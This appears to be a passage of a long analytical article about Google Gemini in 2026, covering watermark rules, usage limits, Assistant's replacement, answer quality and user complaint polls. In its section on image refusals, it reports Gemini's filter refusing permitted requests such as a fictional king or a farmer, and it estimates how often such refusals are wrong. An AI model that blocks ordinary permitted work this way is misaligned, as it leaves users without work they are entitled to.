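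In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add machine-readable marks, so an older model may have a later deadline than a new one. Some companies were already acting on the EU's rules in August. Ammon News' *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermark* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch report, mentions that Anthropic had begun to watermark Claude's text and files to comply with them.

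California's law requires large AI companies to offer a visible disclosure but lets users decline it, much as Google's Media Watermark setting does. The star may not be clear enough to count as that disclosure, since many people won't know what it means.

China has the strictest rules of the three, but a company there can still supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labeling it. The company must keep a record of the request for at least six months. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* gives China as an example of a country where the logo must stay. This makes little practical difference, because Google doesn't officially offer the Gemini app in mainland China.

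Google could therefore make the logo optional in much of the world without removing any mark that EU or California law requires on every picture. Those laws would have made it much harder to remove SynthID and C2PA as well.

### Clean pictures and viewers who don't check

People who make pictures for work have a good case for the August setting. A shop owner who needs a banner or a teacher preparing slides isn't trying to deceive anyone and doesn't want another company's logo in the corner. Android Authority pointed out in July that Gemini's competitor ChatGPT no longer used a visible mark, and that Midjourney, another image generator, didn't either. Keeping the star made Gemini less attractive and did little to reduce the supply of unmarked AI pictures.

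Gizchina argued that the logo did little to prevent deception because anyone who wanted to mislead people could crop or edit it out. This is true of deliberate fraud, but much misleading material spreads by accident. For example, someone might make a picture of a flooded street as a joke, and a friend might share it without explaining the joke, so that people who see it later think it's news. Nobody who shared the picture had a reason to remove the logo, so it might still have been there to warn later viewers.

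SynthID can't replace the logo in such a case unless someone thinks to check. Google added image checks to the Gemini app on November 20, 2025, according to *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025). At I/O in May 2026, Google said people had used its SynthID verification tools 50 million times, according to 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio*. That averages fewer than 300,000 checks a day worldwide, for an app with hundreds of millions of monthly users, so most of the AI pictures people see probably go unchecked.

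Google has since made checking easier. In May it began adding the same checks to Search and the Chrome browser, where people are more likely to come across a suspicious picture. In August it released Credentio, free code that lets other developers read C2PA records inside their own apps. A messaging app could use it to label AI pictures automatically, so viewers wouldn't have to check for themselves. This would work only for files that still had their records, so a screenshot would lose the label.

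Other companies have drawn a different conclusion from the same problem. Adobe's *Watermarks for Generative AI content FAQ* describes an industry shift towards adding visible labels alongside hidden records, because consumers recognize visible labels more easily. Adobe sells image-making tools, so it has as much reason as Google to dislike visible marks in the corner of a picture.

Woodward said Google was "striking a balance here between creative control and safety". That balance depends largely on the default setting, because most people never change most settings. Many casual pictures will therefore keep the star logo, while people who want a clean image can remove it. The disadvantage is mainly for viewers of pictures whose makers removed the logo, which may well be the most polished and convincing ones.

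### What Gemini refuses to draw

Google's restrictions on images of real people predate Nano Banana. When Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people in August 2024, after a six-month pause, it said it would not support photorealistic images of identifiable individuals. The rules have become more complicated since then because users can now upload photos of themselves for Gemini to edit.

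*Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* (Ricker, 2025) reported that Google had no official list of banned content, but that Gemini normally filtered requests involving real figures such as the president. Without such a list, users often can't tell whether Google meant to forbid a failed request or the filter made a mistake.

Complaints on Google's developer forum show how different these refusals can be:

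- In *Critical Usability Failure*, a user asked for the shadow of a king having his crown knocked off. Gemini refused under its rules on public figures, although the user had not named a real king.
- *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter* came from a developer building a service that puts a celebrity artist into short videos. The developer reported having a signed license from the artist, but the filter blocked the artist's photos anyway.
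- In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow* (2026), a subscriber reported that from July 15 Flow would make a portrait of a smiling woman but not of a smiling woman holding a notebook. It also refused a farmer in a wheat field.

Only the king case looks like a clear mistake by the public-figure filter. The developer's request did involve a celebrity, so the filter worked as designed, but it wasn't designed to account for consent. That case arose in Vertex AI, Google's service for developers, whose rules may differ from the Gemini app's. The farmer case probably has nothing to do with celebrities, since the warning in Flow was only that the picture might violate Google's policies.

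Without loosening its rule, Google could fix the first kind of refusal by improving the software that determines whether a prompt refers to a real person. To fix the second, it would need to verify that a license is genuine, which is feasible for a few business customers but much harder for a billion app users.

When harmful requests are rare, most of the refusals from even a very accurate filter can be wrong. In a hypothetical million image requests, 1,000 are attempts to make a damaging fake. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would make 950 correct refusals and 9,990 wrong ones. About nine in ten people who saw a refusal would have done nothing wrong, and they are the ones likely to complain to Woodward.

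### Why Google may have kept the limits

Woodward gave no reason for keeping the limits "as-is right now". The most likely reason is that a convincing fake can seriously harm someone who never agreed to appear in it.

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post got tens of millions of views before it was removed. That August, Donald Trump shared images, some of them AI-made, suggesting that Swift and her fans supported his presidential campaign. Swift cited the images when she endorsed his opponent the following month. Google would presumably block the explicit images under its rules on sexual content, whoever they showed. The political images are a better argument for a rule about likeness, because a picture of a singer in a patriotic costume is harmless unless someone uses it to claim an endorsement.

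The image generator can't detect how a user will use a picture. The same portrait of an actor could illustrate a fan's birthday card or a fraudulent investment advertisement. A rule against generating the actor's likeness blocks both, but enforcing a rule against only harmful uses would depend on what users say they intend.

The limits can also block caricature and satire of powerful people, which are old and valuable forms of speech, and a filter that refuses to depict a fictional king is poor at recognizing them. People who want a deepfake can use another company's generator, so much of the burden may fall on honest users. The filters around the rule have also had large gaps. Ricker easily got Gemini to make pictures of a second shooter at Dealey Plaza, where President Kennedy was killed, and of the White House on fire.

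Those pictures are evidence that Google's filters missed some obvious misinformation in November 2025. They are weaker evidence against the likeness rule, because a picture of the White House burning doesn't have to show anyone's face. If anything, they suggest Google should also pay attention to fake events.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep refusing photorealistic fakes of real people, allow more images that are obviously cartoons, and fix mistakes like the one about the king. Google could do much of this without dropping the most important protection. But it did not commit to any of this when it said "as-is", and it has not clearly said since whether the limits have changed. The August announcement covered only watermarks.

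That announcement made the likeness limits more important. Before August 14, a fake endorsement made on a free Gemini account would at least have had a logo in the corner when it was generated. If Google had granted both requests, the same user could have made a realistic picture of a politician with no logo, and most people who saw it would have had no warning unless they checked the file.

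## Whether the list matched users' complaints, and whether users saw improvement

Woodward's ten requests were real complaints, but there is little reason to think they were the ten most common among Gemini's users. Usage limits, wrong answers and tasks that Google Assistant did better all drew loud complaints in 2026, and none of them is named on the list.

### What the ranking can show

A random sample of 1,700 users would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points for a complaint that half of users share (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,700)), and a smaller margin for rarer complaints. If 20% of such a sample complained about Workspace, the share among all users would very probably be between 18% and 22%.

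The margin-of-error formula assumes that every user is equally likely to be included, but the people who answered Woodward chose to reply. Even with 17,000 replies, which would shrink the calculated margin to less than one percentage point, the same kinds of people would still be missing.

Suppose that out of a million users, 200,000 are annoyed when Gemini gets simple facts wrong, and 50,000 want to connect their own MCP server. The second group is more likely to reply because it includes many developers. If one in 1,000 of the first group replies and one in 100 of the second, Woodward gets 200 replies about facts and 500 about MCP. MCP gets more replies even though four times as many people are annoyed by the factual errors.

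Something like this may explain why MCP and custom skills came fourth, ahead of dictation and scrolling, even though everyone who uses the app on a phone has to scroll and most people who ask Gemini for a recipe have never heard of MCP.

The wording of the question probably also affected which complaints people made. Woodward asked what Gemini still couldn't do well, which invites people to name faults and missing features. A subscriber who was happy with the answers but kept running out of quota might not have counted the quota as something Gemini did badly.

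The ranking can also depend on how Woodward grouped the replies, which the post that 9to5Google reproduced doesn't explain. For example, 200 replies about wrong answers could rank first as one complaint, but might miss the top ten if split evenly into wrong facts, ignored instructions, bad arithmetic and forgotten context. Workspace's first place is less likely to depend on the grouping, since Woodward described that result as clear.

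Reviews and forum posts are also self-selected. They can reveal faults, since one careful description is enough to show that something can go wrong, but they can't show how often it does. Woodward's list did not include two problems that reviewers described on Gemini's App Store page. One reviewer wrote that the app brought up a mosque in a chat about a tailoring business, and another wrote that long chats got stuck on a loading screen or displayed only the latest messages.

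People who review apps and people who reply to executives on X are different groups, so a complaint that appears in several such places is less likely to matter to only one group.

### Usage limits

The compute-based limits that Google introduced in May caused an immediate backlash. Google's help page *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* gives each plan's allowance as a multiple of another plan's. The table converts these to multiples of the free allowance and adds the types of model each plan included after a second change in October.

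| Plan | Allowance, compared with the free plan | Model types after the October change |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Standard | Flash-Lite |
| AI Plus | 2 times | Flash-Lite and Flash |
| AI Pro | 4 times | Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro |
| AI Ultra, $100 | 20 times | Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro |
| AI Ultra, $200 | 80 times | Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro |

The page doesn't define the standard allowance, so subscribers can't work out how many prompts or hours they are paying for. Google could cut every plan's allowance by the same proportion and the multiples would still be correct.

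On May 20 PiunikaWeb (2026) collected complaints from subscribers. One had used half of a five-hour allowance on five simple exchanges, and their Reddit post about it got more than 750 upvotes in under a day. Summarizing a single document took over a quarter of another subscriber's usage, and an Ultra subscriber ran out after making five videos. Android Authority's *Gemini's new limits are already frustrating users* (2026) added that several people had reportedly canceled, and that Google had not emailed all subscribers about the new limits.

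Android Central's *The Google AI Pro plan just got a quiet downgrade* says its writer hadn't seen the allowance drain as fast as others reported. Big differences between users are to be expected, since long chats and large files use more of the allowance. The article also notes that the limits apply across Flow and Antigravity, so someone who makes videos in the morning may have little left for chatting in the afternoon.

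According to PiunikaWeb, Google responded by resetting everyone's usage within a day or so and permanently tripling the limits on paid plans, though it isn't clear whether the tripling covered the Gemini app or only Antigravity. Google made more changes at the end of the month, including the cap on what one Pro prompt could use. *Google adjusts Gemini's new usage limits in response to complaints* (Li, 2026) reported that failed requests would no longer count toward the limits, and that Google had fixed a bug that let one or two videos use up some people's quotas.

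These fixes may be why limits didn't reach the top ten six weeks later. Google would also have found it hard to promise much more. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reported in late June that Google had restricted how much Meta could use its models because demand exceeded computing capacity.

Users made the complaint again in October. *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* (Mehta, 2026) reported that AI Plus subscribers would lose 3.1 Pro, in addition to the October 9 cuts for free users. Android Authority then asked its readers whether this was fair, and *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well* (Walker, 2026) gave the results on October 13. Just under 60% of more than 3,300 voters objected to all the cuts. Another 25% accepted them for free users but not for AI Plus subscribers, so roughly 85% opposed removing models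 from paying subscribers.

One reader paid $80 in March for a year of AI Plus and lost access to the Pro model seven months later. This reader had a stronger grievance than free users did, because Google changed what the subscription included after taking the money. Google later gave free users a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which should have eased some of their complaints.

By December the most expensive plan was affected too. McNeal (2026), in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits*, described one subscriber's measurements from before and after the allowance reset on December 1. The weekly allowance on the $200 plan had fallen from about 2,200 units to nearly 1,300, with usage weighted by the standard prices Google charges developers. The subscriber also said the five-hour limit no longer worked as a hard cap, so a single large job could use up much more of a week's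 allowance.

Users also reported that Google had removed two cheaper models, 3.8 Flash and Argon, which left them with models like Carbon that use up the allowance faster. Carbon's introductory discount, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put at 50%, had ended the day before the reset. If use of the allowance follows Carbon's price, and the 40% figure doesn't already include the price increase, someone who uses only Carbon could now get about 30% as much work done in a week as in November.

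Google hadn't announced a cut, and the 40% figure comes from one person's records. TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* traced the complaints to a Reddit forum for Antigravity, so they may come mostly from programmers who run agents for hours. Ordinary chat users on Ultra may not have noticed a change.

### Tasks that Google Assistant did better

Until September, many Android users who disliked Gemini as a voice assistant could switch back to Google Assistant. Google then removed that option. According to Sharma (2026), in *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant*, Google emailed users that the removal would begin on September 4 and take several weeks. It was widespread by September 28, according to Li (2026), in *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*.

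Gemini's replacement of Assistant covered phones and paired devices, such as watches, earbuds and cars with Android Auto. Smart speakers and displays kept Assistant. Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, noted that Assistant could carry out some commands offline but the Gemini app could not carry out any. Reddit users said smart home controls and routines had been more reliable under Assistant.

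In October, Sharma (2026), in *Users say 'Gemini as the Google Assistant is a disaster'*, gathered more complaints from Reddit:

- Gemini said that a contact didn't exist, or called a nearby business with a similar name.
- Setting an alarm took several attempts.
- One person had stopped using Gemini for kitchen timers and now asked their partner, who has an iPhone, to set them.
- Commands in Android Auto froze for a minute or two and then failed.

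Drivers had reported similar trouble before the removal was complete. *Android Auto Users Aren't Happy With Gemini* (Wanjala, 2026) retells the case of someone who asked Gemini to text their wife their arrival time. It worked one day, but the next day Gemini replied that it couldn't.

That looks like a tool-calling failure. The app could evidently send the text, since it had done so a day earlier, but the model didn't make the request. So Woodward may have counted some complaints like this under his second item. But "tool calling" is a developer's term that someone whose egg timer didn't go off would be unlikely to use. Gemini's trouble with basic commands was also an old complaint. Missing Assistant features were among the things Google promised to fix in February 2024.

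Android Authority also polled its readers about the switch. *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (Walker, 2026) reports the results after 909 votes. Gemini was a downgrade for 46%, who wanted Assistant back, while 19% thought it fine for AI tasks but poor at basic commands, 17% found it mixed and 10% considered it an improvement. The other 8% hadn't used it as their assistant. Excluding them, half wanted Assistant back and about one in nine considered Gemini an improvement.

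People who had just lost a familiar tool were more likely than others to vote, and some of their annoyance will fade as they learn which commands work. Learning commands won't help when a timer fails to start, though. Woodward's list came two months before the removal began, so it couldn't have captured most of this anger.

### Wrong answers

Complaints about the quality of Gemini's answers predate the May redesign. A post on Google's developer forum, *A Serious Wake-Up Call Before I/O* (2026), accused Gemini of ignoring users' saved instructions and giving shallow, shortened answers. It also described NotebookLM inventing word-for-word quotations that weren't in a user's uploaded documents, which is especially harmful in a research tool. The post was written on behalf of a community of developers, but it had six likes, so it should count as one user's detailed account.

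Google's newest models do much better on at least one kind of error. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a set of questions called AA-Omniscience to measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. In October it found that Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% of the questions it could not answer correctly, Gemini 4 Carbon on 11%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%.

The improvement over Google's older models is large. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, guessed on 88% of such questions. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the next model, 3.1 Pro, cut this by 38 percentage points, to about 50%. Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, which now has 3,000 questions, so the older figures may not be exactly comparable, but the fall from 50% to 4% is too large for this to matter much.

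These percentages are easy to misread. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, answers 500 correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest, giving 20 wrong answers and declining to answer 480 times. A second model answers 600 correctly and guesses on half of the rest, giving 200 wrong answers and declining 200 times. The first model is far safer for someone who won't check the answers, but a user who checks everything may find the second more helpful because it answers more questions correctly.

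*Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) called Carbon the "least likely to hallucinate" in its headline, but Argon guessed less on this measure. Carbon did have the best overall AA-Omniscience score, which also depends on how many questions a model gets right.

The test doesn't cover everything that users mean by a wrong answer. Its questions are about facts, so a model could do well on it and still lose track of a long conversation, ignore a saved instruction or call the wrong contact. Nor does it measure the problem reported by the reviewer whose chat about tailoring turned to a mosque.

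### What the November poll can show

On November 3 Android Authority published the result of a poll that asked whether Gemini had "gotten worse in recent months". As Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reported, it drew more than 1,200 votes:

| Answer | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Yes, it has | Over 60% |
| No, it hasn't | Just under 20% |
| I'm not sure | 14.6% |
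| I don't use Gemini | 5.6% |

Among respondents who use Gemini, just under 65% thought it had got worse. The margin of error for a random sample of 1,200 would be about three points, so chance alone can't explain a majority that large.

Self-selection could explain much of the poll's result. If 30% of the site's readers thought Gemini had got worse, and they were three and a half times as likely to vote as everyone else, they would cast 60% of the votes. The poll also appeared under an article that asked whether Gemini was getting "dumber" and quoted several people who thought so. Readers who were content with Gemini had less reason to open the article.

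The poll also lacked an option for saying that Gemini had improved, so users who thought it had and users who had noticed no change both had to choose "No, it hasn't". Walker took the unsure votes as a sign that Gemini had not perceptibly improved or worsened, but some of those voters may have used it too little to judge.

The vote was also badly timed for Google. It opened on October 14, five days after free users lost the Flash and Pro models and one day after Argon reached paying subscribers, so early voters had felt the cut but hardly any could have spent much time with the new model. The question covered Gemini as a whole, so someone whose phone had just lost Assistant could vote "Yes" without having a complaint about the chat app.

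The poll is good evidence that dissatisfaction was widespread among the Android Authority readers who chose to vote. It can't show what share of a billion users felt the same way, or whether Gemini's answers had become less accurate. But Google shouldn't dismiss it, because the specific complaints about limits and Assistant match changes Google made.

### How models can improve while users report decline

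Artificial Analysis tests a particular model under fixed conditions, but a user gets whichever model their plan and remaining allowance provide. The model a user gets can become worse even when Google's best model improves.

Suppose a subscriber sends 40 prompts in an afternoon to a model that gets 10% of them wrong, so four answers are wrong. Google then releases a model that gets only 5% wrong, but it uses up the subscriber's allowance after ten prompts. The app handles the other 30 with a smaller model that gets 20% wrong. The subscriber now gets six or seven wrong answers, although Google has halved the error rate of its best model.

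Google (2026) announced in May that the Gemini app would move users who reached the cap on its biggest models to smaller ones. Some users told Android Authority that Gemini had also switched them from Pro to Flash because of high demand. Google later said that a user's chosen model changes only when the user changes it or reaches a cap, according to Quartz (2026). Those users may have reached a cap without realizing it, or Google may have changed the app before making that statement.

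Losing Flash in October had a similar effect on free users, without any switching. A user in the October thread that Walker quoted found image generation notably worse with Flash-Lite.

New effort settings can also affect the answers. By October, users could choose low, medium or high effort for each model, and higher effort used more of their allowance. Artificial Analysis tested Argon and Carbon at high effort, so people who chose a lower setting to save their allowance weren't getting the performance it measured. One Reddit user thought all the models had become "dumber" after this update, and another felt the settings made no difference.

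Several complaints were about short answers. A reader who responded to the November poll guessed that Gemini's answers had become about five times less comprehensive, and suspected Google of saving on computing. The suspicion is reasonable because shorter answers cost less to produce, but a reader's impression can't establish Google's motive. Meanwhile, people who missed Assistant complained that Gemini talked too much. Since September, the same app on Android phones has had to satisfy both people who want just a beep when they set a timer and people who want a detailed analysis of a contract.

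Expectations rose as well. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability, four points ahead of Anthropic's best entry. In late September, Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported scores of 30 for 3.1 Pro and 53 for both Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The firm had revised the index since February, so the scores don't show that 3.1 Pro itself had declined, but it had fallen far behind newer models. Even Google's lighter Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September, scored about 41. A subscriber who stayed with 3.1 Pro and also used ChatGPT could have noticed Gemini getting worse by comparison all summer, even if the model hadn't changed.

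AI Pro and Ultra subscribers who mostly ask factual questions were therefore the most likely to see better answers by December, provided they stayed within their usage limits. Free users probably had a worse experience in autumn than in summer, until Hydrogen arrived. Regardless of benchmark results, Android users who had relied on Assistant for calls and timers had good reason to feel that their phones had got worse.

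Gemini's growth to more than a billion monthly users doesn't contradict this. The growth is some evidence that many people find Gemini useful, since people tend to leave an app that keeps failing them. But Google was also removing Assistant from Android phones between July and October, when it reported its most recent 50 million new users. If Google counts people who now set their alarms with Gemini, some of the growth came from users who had no choice.
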